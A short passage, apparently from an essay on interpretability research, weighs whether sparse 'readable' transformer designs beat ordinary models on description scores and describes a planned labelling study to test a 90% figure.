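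If Goodfire's claim is wrong, the case for special designs is much broader. The Sparse Transformer has much higher description scores than an ordinary model with the same loss, and that lead would then be a fair sign of what developers gain by building in readable units. But those models are tiny, and Cammarata's argument is mostly about large ones. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test the 90% figure. Applying the same labelling procedure to a large readable model and an ordinary one of equal loss would measure the advantage directly.
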